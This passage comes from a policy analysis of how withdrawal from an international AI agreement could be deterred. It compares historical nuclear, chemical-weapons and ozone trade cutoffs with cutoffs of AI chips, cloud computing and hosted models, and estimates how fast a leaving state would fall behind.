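| 2004–05 | Heavy-water reactors | 67% |
| 2005–06 | Heavy-water reactors | 64% |
| 2006–07 | Heavy-water reactors | 54% |
| 2007–08 | Heavy-water reactors | 50% |
| 2008–09 | All reactors | about 50% |
| 2009–10 | All reactors | 61% |
| 2013–14 | All reactors | 83% |

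The figures up to 2007–08 come from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's report *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008), and the later ones from government answers to parliament. Heavy-water reactors made up most of the fleet, so the two series are roughly comparable.

Between 2002–03 and 2007–08, India increased the capacity of its heavy-water reactors by almost half, but their annual output fell from 16.8 to 14.4 billion kilowatt-hours. The auditor put the total lost output at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, worth about 60 billion rupees, or roughly $1.4 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

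A fuel shortage clearly limited India's nuclear output. Tarapur's two oldest reactors, which ran on imported uranium, had capacity factors of 88% and 98% in 2006–07. Reactors running on Indian uranium had capacity factors between 42% and 72% that year, according to the Government of India's *Non-Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2009).

But the auditor blamed India's own agencies, rather than the embargo, because they had failed to mine the country's uranium in time. India's deposits could supply 10,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors for 40 years. Geologists finished exploring a good deposit at Domiasiat in 1992, but mining had not begun fifteen years later. In the early 1990s the Department of Atomic Energy had let new mining projects close because uranium stocks were growing. It later won approval for four new reactors although one of its own committees had warned of a coming shortage.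 The department replied that local opposition and slow permits had delayed the mines, and that years of technology denial justified continuing the building programme.

Both explanations can be true. India could not make up for its planning mistakes by buying uranium abroad, as a country with access to the world market could have. The fuel embargo therefore did its greatest measurable damage about thirty years after the test that provoked it.

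### Readmission without disarmament

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from the rule requiring safeguards on all facilities. India then signed uranium contracts with companies in France, Russia, Kazakhstan and later Uzbekistan, according to the Government of India's *Shortage of Atomic Fuel* (2014).

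India's nuclear power output rose from 14.9 billion kilowatt-hours in 2008–09 to 35.3 billion in 2013–14. The Government of India's *Growth in Atomic Energy Sector* (2015) links this growth to international cooperation. Some of the growth had other causes, since India had added about a sixth to its capacity and several reactors had been shut for maintenance in 2008–09.

Records for individual reactors also suggest that imports do not explain all of the improvement. Four reactors switched from Indian to imported uranium after India placed them under safeguards in 2010–11, according to the Government of India's *Capacity of Atomic Plants* (2012). The three already running in 2008–09 had an average capacity factor of 59% that year, and about 92% in 2012–13 based on Government of India generation figures. Six reactors of the same size that stayed on Indian uranium rose nearly as much, from 43%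 to about 71%. New mines helped those six, and the imports probably did too, because the reactors that had switched no longer used domestic fuel.

Exclusion did not stop India from becoming a nuclear power. India tested five more devices in May 1998, has built an arsenal since, and has never joined the NPT. The embargo mainly hurt its nuclear power stations, which supplied only about 3% of the country's electricity in 2002. India could still make plutonium for weapons in its own reactors with its own uranium, and successive governments cared more about deterring China and Pakistan than about cheaper nuclear electricity.

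India accepted inspections at its civilian reactors in exchange for renewed trade, but it kept its weapons. The suppliers readmitted it more because Washington wanted closer relations than because of any change in Indian nuclear policy. A government considering leaving a regime today could reasonably conclude that a large, strategically useful country can wait out a cutoff.

Readmitting India to nuclear trade may have given suppliers more influence over it than excluding it did. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, expects India to depend more on foreign uranium as it builds more reactors. An Indian government weighing another nuclear test would now have to consider losing fuel for a much larger fleet.

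### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains less common industrial chemicals that could be used to make weapons, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which companies use to make plastics.

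Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not export Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties, according to the American regulations in the eCFR. The ban on Schedule 2 exports began three years after the convention took effect. For Schedule 3 exports, the buyer's government must supply an end-use certificate in which it names the end users, quantities and purpose, and promises that the chemicals won't be used for weapons or passed on to another country. The members were supposed to consider tighter rules for Schedule 3 after five years, but they never agreed on a ban.

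A state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention can still buy the chemicals that matter most to its economy if it provides an end-use certificate. It loses access to Schedule 1 chemicals, which it has little legitimate reason to import, and to Schedule 2 chemicals, for which industry often has substitutes.

Membership still grew quickly. Pillsbury Madison & Sutro's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's advice to its clients, reports that more than 70 countries had ratified the convention when it took effect. Since then, membership has risen to 193. The best evidence that the trade rules contributed comes from the United States. Before the Senate voted in April 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could put about $600 million a year in exports at risk. The association wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so it had a reason to choose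 a high figure. Senators also had security arguments to consider.

The trade rules had much less effect on governments that wanted to keep chemical weapons. Syria stayed outside the convention until 2013 and joined only after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside. For them the decision is about security, and the loss of some industrial chemicals is too small to change it.

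### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the strongest record of the three. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and to stop exporting to them three years later, according to UNEP's *Article 4*. Members also agreed to ban imports of certain products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. They were to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, which would have covered much of the world's electronics. A non-party could avoid these measures by showing that it was obeying the protocol's limits.

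Most of what is known about the effects comes from the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Its main example is South Korea, whose factories made 36% of the CFCs the country consumed in 1989 and 52% in 1990. The country could probably have become self-sufficient, so cutting off its supply of CFCs would have achieved little. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989. The trade measures threatened its access to the American and European markets, and it joined the protocol in 1992.

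The following year an expert panel advised against banning goods made with CFCs, because nobody could detect whether a manufacturer had used them to clean a circuit board, and the members dropped the idea. Members therefore could not have carried out part of the threat to South Korea's exporters, though nobody knew this for certain when South Korea joined.

The Montreal Protocol had included trade rules since 1987, but apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. India and China, with almost 40% of the world's population, said they would join only if they received enough financial help. At a meeting in London in 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs developing countries would face. It started with $160 million for 1991–93, and the members set aside another $80 million for when India and China joined.

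By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The OECD report says the influence of money, trade measures and other incentives is "impossible to disaggregate". It suggests, however, that the fund attracted the largest developing countries, and that their accession shrank the market outside the protocol, giving every remaining non-party a stronger reason to join.

Joining was also fairly easy. Developing countries that joined got help and ten extra years to phase out CFCs, while those that stayed out risked losing their imports all at once. Substitutes turned out to be better and less expensive than industry had predicted. Few governments had a strong reason to want CFCs for their own sake, so even a moderate loss of trade could outweigh the benefit of staying out.

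### How AI chips compare

Advanced AI chips are hard to replace, probably harder than anything in these three cases. India had its own uranium and only needed to mine it, and South Korea was already making CFCs. Chips are more like the reactor technology that India spent decades learning to build, and making them depends on a handful of supplier states.

A chip cutoff would also directly limit the activity an AI regime forbids, because training a forbidden model takes the same chips that members would refuse to sell. The nuclear embargo hurt India's power stations, but India could continue its weapons programme with domestic material.

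It is much less certain that suppliers would stay united. A small group of suppliers can coordinate more easily, but it can then matter more if one changes its mind. France and later Russia supplied fuel to Tarapur, and the United States, which had pushed hardest for the restrictions in the 1970s, led the campaign to lift them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that shared export controls on chips look difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

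Chips are also harder to supervise than nuclear material. The IAEA has decades of experience accounting for uranium and plutonium, and its inspectors can return to the same plant year after year. Chip export rules depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale, whether a buyer has sent it on through a third country, and whether a barred user is renting computing power elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to find out any of this.

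Renting AI chips has no real equivalent in the older cases. A company can train a model on chips in another country, whereas India could use foreign uranium in its power stations only after it was delivered. Drafters have mostly overlooked this difference. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three of them include export controls on AI chips, and only one, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would restrict cloud access for non-parties.

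Cutting off chips would also take longer to have an effect than cutting off nuclear fuel, because a reactor needs fresh fuel regularly, while a state that left could keep using the chips it already had. Members could copy the nuclear right of return by making chip sales conditional on the buyer returning the chips if it leaves, but a government that had just left to build a forbidden model would be unlikely to comply.

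The South Korean case suggests that members could also put pressure on a state that leaves by refusing its exports. They could bar its AI services from their markets, but it would be much harder to bar ordinary products that its companies had designed or programmed with a forbidden model. Those products might carry as little trace of the model as a circuit board does of the solvent used to clean it.

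A supply cutoff gives a state a reason to join or stay in an agreement only if members are exempt from it. The draft by Scher and colleagues meets this condition for chips, because members could normally buy them from one another, while sales to non-parties would normally be refused. Their other precedent, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), did not meet it. The United States and its allies used CoCom during the Cold War to keep advanced technology, including semiconductors, from the communist states, and the Soviet Union could not become an approved customer by signing an agreement. Present American chip controls on China are similar in this respect, since there is no regime China could join to have them lifted.

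## How much would losing chips and cloud computing hurt, and how soon?

A state that left an AI regime would keep the chips already installed in its data centres. A cutoff would stop it from buying more, so its computing capacity would level off while the members' capacity kept growing. Computing that it rents abroad could disappear much faster, because the cloud company can close its account.

US export policy has also restricted new chips more than installed ones. In May 2026 the Commerce Department told exporters they need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign branches of Chinese companies. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. A harsher regime might also cut off repairs and software updates, and hardware locks might one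 day let outsiders disable a departing state's chips. Without such measures, the damage from a chip cutoff builds up over years.

### How fast a leaver falls behind

Suppose a state that leaves the regime and a typical member each start with 100 units of computing capacity. The member's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. The leaver can't buy chips and loses 10% of its stock each year to failures. After one year the leaver has 90 units, or 36% of the member's 250. After two years it has 81 units, or 13% of the member's 625.

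A leaver that can make 30 units a year in its own factories does better, with 120 units after one year (48%) and 138 after two (22%). The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Members' yearly growth | Leaver's yearly losses | Made at home each year | Rented abroad at the start | Share of a member's capacity after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
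| 2.5-fold | 10% | 0 | 0 | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 2.5-fold | 10% | 30 | 0 | 48% | 22% | 10% |
| 2.5-fold | 25% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 10% | 0 | 0 | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| 2.5-fold | 10% | 0 | 40 | 22% | 8% | 3% |

How far a leaver would fall behind depends most on how fast the members' computing capacity grows. In *Data Insights*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year. Growth could slow, as it already has since 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If capacity grew 1.5-fold a year, a leaver would still have more than a third of a member's capacity after two years.

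The loss rate matters less. The 10% figure is an assumption, and the true rate could well be higher because AI chips typically last only a few years. But even at 25% a year, the leaver's share after one year would be 30% instead of 36%.

After two years, the leaver would still have 81 of its original 100 units and could run most of the AI services it ran before. It would have missed out on growth, and how much that matters depends on why it left. The lost growth would badly hurt a government that wants its companies to compete with the members' companies, but a government that only wants to train one forbidden model might already have enough chips.

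A state that rents computing power is in a weaker position. In the last row of the table, 40 of the leaver's 100 units are in foreign data centres, so it drops to 60 as soon as the cutoff begins. A country that rents all its computing power would lose it all at once, and many countries probably depend heavily on renting. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all of them except Meta are major cloud providers. The leaver could seize a foreign company's data centre on its own territory, but would then have to run it without the company's help.

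A state could also stockpile chips before announcing its withdrawal. In the first row of the table, the leaver's share falls by half roughly every eight months, so doubling its stock beforehand would delay its decline by about eight months. Members could stop sales as soon as they received notice, but by then the chips might already be installed. Selling a member chip-making machinery carries a longer-lasting risk, because the state could keep making chips after it left for as long as it could maintain the machines.

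The example also assumes that members can buy as many chips as they want. A regime might instead give each member a quota, as the United States once planned to do for most countries. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced, a country in the middle tier could have imported a total of 49,901 H100s or their equivalent through 2027. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this quota would have covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. A fixed quota becomes a smaller share of the world's computing capacity each year, so the membership that provides it becomes less valuable. A member with such a quota would lose much less by leaving than the table suggests.

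### Why a chip cutoff needs a cloud cutoff

Refusing to sell chips achieves little if the buyer can rent them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that can't legally buy one of Nvidia's best processors can still use one located outside China over the internet.

The United States took four years to act against this. It restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. Some exporters later doubted whether that requirement still applied, because the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Guidance issued in May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But Chinese companies could generally still rent chips from foreign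 owners.

CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. According to Epoch AI, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle uses about 1.1 gigawatts and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At that ratio, 628 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against such arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers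 computing for companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The threshold is 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide these customers with about 760 H100s before the rule applies. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. The rule also covers a data centre that bought chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

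BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption. The rule aims to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

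Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". So even for chips already running in Malaysia, the threat is to withhold the operator's next chips. This threat should work well on an operator that plans to expand. An operator that earns most of its money from Chinese customers and has enough chips for several years might take the risk.

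Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing the rule could take away from China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would match the speed of the chips rented. Losing even the low end would be serious, but the high end is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. That article estimates from workloads that all of China's AI activity needs about 2.8 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guesswork.

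Like the rule, an AI regime could check where a customer is headquartered, but a company from a state that has left could still rent cloud computing through an intermediary that hides its ownership.

### Megaspeed and smuggled chips

The dispute that preceded the rule centres on Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to sell computing to Chinese companies. American officials suspect that it also sent some of the chips to China, which would have broken US law.

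Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites investigative reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most are newer and faster. Some may never have reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

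The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, when it cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). If an AI regime took as long to act against middlemen supplying a state that had left, that state could stockpile chips in the meantime.

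Smuggling goes well beyond one company. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled the total up on the assumption that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, which gave a median of about 530,000. Its second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sold, was about 700,000.

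Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade statistics also point to large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

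Small shipments add to the number of restricted chips that reach China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled them into much larger contracts.

Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price. At those prices, a state that left the regime would get half to two-thirds as many chips as a member with the same budget. That is a heavy cost but far less than a complete cutoff, and a rich government might accept it. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, and the government of a state that left would have just as little reason to stop the trade.

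### What the controls have done to China

China provides the best available evidence of how exclusion affects a country's AI. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and the share had been falling. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that. Including smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to 8% or 9%. Epoch AI's separate count from customs records is similar, with about 10% of the capacity installed since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States.

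China's own chip industry is large, but small next to Nvidia. By early 2026 Huawei had become China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

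These figures allow a rough version of the earlier example for China, on the supposition that all foreign supply had stopped at the end of 2025. The calculation goes as follows:

- The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. China had about 1.8 million of them, counting smuggled chips.
- At 2.6-fold growth, the world would add about 32 million in 2026. If Nvidia made two-thirds of these, which is an assumption, 4% of its output would be about 850,000.
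- Huawei could therefore add at most about 47 units a year for every 100 that China had. Since 4% is an upper limit, the calculation uses 45 and holds it constant.
- With losses of 10% a year, China would have 135 units after one year and about 167 after two, while everyone else went from 100 to 260 and then 676.

China's computing capacity would grow by two-thirds in two years, but its share of the world total would fall from about 9% to 5% after one year and a little over 2% after two. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, the share would be about 6% after one year and 3% after two. Other Chinese chipmakers would raise the share somewhat, while a cutoff of memory and machinery could lower it by reducing Huawei's output.

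China's models have fallen behind much less than its chip supply has. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of cyber capabilities in October 2026. It performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

Several things may explain why the gap in models is so small when the gap in chips is so large. A company needs only enough chips for its own training runs, not a large share of the world's supply. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate were comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, learn from published research and study American models.

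Chinese companies' lag can't be attributed to chips alone. Talent, money and data also matter, and the companies might have trailed by some months even with unlimited chip imports. Nobody can observe how they would have done without the export controls.

The chip shortage may harm the use of AI more than its development. A company that has trained a good model still needs a great many chips to serve hundreds of millions of users. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China could explain much of that difference, but it is also consistent with a shortage of chips.

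For most countries, a full cutoff would be worse than what China has experienced. China has been able to buy weaker chips legally for much of the period, including almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 before the United States restricted it in April 2025. It also has a large chip industry, huge companies with the money to rent computing power abroad, and an established black market. A country that left without these advantages would be closer to the first row of the table than to China's position, provided that suppliers enforced the cutoff.

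US controls already cause most of China's shortfall, so leaving an AI regime would bring that shortfall back only if membership had lifted the controls. The United States has sometimes relaxed them without such a regime. In January 2026, for instance, it began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced.

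Restoring China's supply through a regime would also make China stronger if it left, because it would keep the chips it had bought as a member. If it doubled its stock under the regime and then left, it would take about eight months to fall to the position it would have been in on the day it left without those purchases.

### A strict limit takes few chips to break

A cutoff is least effective against a state that wants to exceed a very low training limit. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers often used in training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of that speed. The calculation is then:

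> 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

A thousand H100s would therefore reach the limit in about 29 days. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, the chips would cost about $31 million, not counting the building and electricity. The next table compares this with a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of Grok 4's training run, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known.

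| H100s available | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | about 1.5 hours | 29 days |

The first row helps explain why Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would need years to exceed the compute limit. But a state that leaves the agreement may keep thousands of chips, and the inspectors would presumably have to leave.

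Many countries could have a thousand H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in a middle-tier country import about 1,700 of them without a licence, as long as it notified the US government. A cloud ban modelled on the November 2026 rule might not help either, because a customer could rent 760 H100s in one data centre without reaching that rule's threshold and train past 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks. That threshold suits the rule's purpose, which was to slow down much larger projects, but an AI regime with a strict limit would need a far lower one.

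A state that left the regime would not get a dangerous model just by training past the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B were already several times over it in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models of any given size more capable. A state that left with 1,000 chips would be a minor problem for some time, but one with 100,000 could do a training run a hundred times larger than the limit in about a month.

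The leaver's share of a member's capacity is a poor guide to this danger. If members have agreed not to train large models, a leaver can overtake their models without keeping up with their growing stock of chips. It needs only enough chips for its planned training run, which it can start as soon as the treaty no longer binds it. Members' capacity might also grow more slowly under such an agreement, since companies would have less reason to buy chips that they are not allowed to use for training.

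Under a regime that allows large training runs and raises its limits over time, as in Finke's scenario, members would keep building bigger models. A state that left would need hundreds of thousands of new chips to match them, so cutting off its supply would hurt it within a year or two. If a state left a strict freeze, the same cutoff might come too late to prevent its first forbidden training run.

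## Would a leaver lose AI models, shared safety research and other benefits?

A cutoff of hosted models would take effect much sooner than a cutoff of chips, because hosted models run on the provider's machines and the provider can end a whole country's access within hours. Members could also withhold safety research, financial help and other benefits. How much a leaver would suffer from any of these losses depends on what it could use instead.

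### Losing hosted models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that hostile users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the order but disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

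Later that month the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers around the world got Fable 5 back the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

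Members of an AI regime would want to cut off one country without cutting off everyone else, so their companies would need a better test than nationality. Anthropic adopted one that covers Chinese companies in September 2025. It had long refused to serve customers in China, but some groups kept access through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic therefore barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, wherever the subsidiary operates. The Decoder reported that the ban includes customers who reach its models through a cloud service.

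An Anthropic executive admitted the company would probably lose some business to competitors, so a regime that wanted to cut off a leaver would have to bind every provider in every member state.

A government that plans to leave could also prepare by using distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. It could collect those answers while it was still a member and keep the model it trained on them. Anthropic gave distillation as one reason for the ownership ban.

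Cutoffs also push other countries to look for alternatives. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the June order was the first time Washington had used what some called a "kill switch" over foreign access to American AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes how French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for Europe to depend less on foreign AI. If Europe follows through, it will have less to fear from the next threat of a cutoff.

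### What a leaver could use instead

A state that lost access to AI models by leaving could replace them mainly with open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot uploaded the full weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Anyone with enough chips could then download and run the model, and nobody can recall those copies.

Open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, they had trailed by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier.

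Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Two appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and others come from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

| Source | What it measured | Lag behind the best closed models |
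|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 in five fields, including mathematics and software | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
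| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer figures are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look stronger than it is.

For most purposes, a delay of about eight months would be tolerable. A ministry that uses AI to translate documents or write software could continue with a model that far behind the leading ones, though its staff would need some weeks or months to adapt their systems. The substitute might even be cheaper. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model in its comparison.

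Cyber defence is different because a few months can matter a great deal. In April 2026, UK AISI tested two new closed models and found some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded. A state could be in trouble if its defenders' AI were several months older than its attackers'.

A leaver would also need chips to run a downloaded model, and the members might cut those off too. But even a country without large data centres could keep some useful AI running for small numbers of users. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less before.

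### Would new open-weight models keep coming?

All these estimates describe a world in which Chinese companies publish strong models every few months. An AI regime that China joined might stop these releases.

Chinese authorities have already discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps.

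President Xi Jinping urged countries in July to "encourage open source", but in the same speech he stressed security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. China does have selfish reasons to keep publishing open weights, which the Jamestown Foundation describes as a hedge against American chip controls and a way to widen the market for Chinese chips.

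Suppose new open-weight releases stop on the day a state leaves, when the best open-weight model is eight months behind the members' hosted models. If the hosted models keep improving at the same pace, the leaver will be 20 months behind after one year and 32 months behind after two, unless it can improve the open-weight model on its own. Losing access to hosted models would then become a serious disadvantage. But the gap would hardly widen under a strict freeze like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

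### Shared safety research

Researchers publish much of their work on AI safety, so a state that left could keep using what it had already read and could also read whatever they published later.

The United States will be in a similar position on climate science. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. American officials can still read its reports, but they lose their influence over the "summaries for policymakers", the short versions that governments negotiate and that most ministers see. A later administration could easily reverse the withdrawal, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

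A state that left an AI regime would lose a similar say over which tests a model must pass and what counts as an acceptable risk. That could cost its AI companies money if they sold in member countries, since they would have to meet standards their government hadn't helped write. A state with no AI companies would have less reason to care. A government may also have given up its influence before it leaves. The United States had already stopped funding and attending UN climate meetings when it announced that it would quit the underlying climate treaty, so the formal exit changed little at first.

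Governments already share some AI safety work without a treaty. Their AI safety institutes formed an international network in 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. The members have tested models together, for instance in different languages, and published their methods and results. Belfield suggests that an International AI Agency could grow out of this network.

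The British and American institutes have also tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI published the results, so any government, including China's, can read them.

Some of what the institutes know stays private, at least for a while:

- *Test questions.* CAISI used a software benchmark for DeepSeek V4 that it had built itself and kept from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass it. A leaver could read the scores but could not run the test on its own models.
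- *Early results.* UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models in internal evaluations before it published any analysis of the subject.
- *Details of incidents and weaknesses.* When the US government restricted Fable 5, its letter gave no details of the problem. Anthropic had only verbal evidence of a way round the safeguards.

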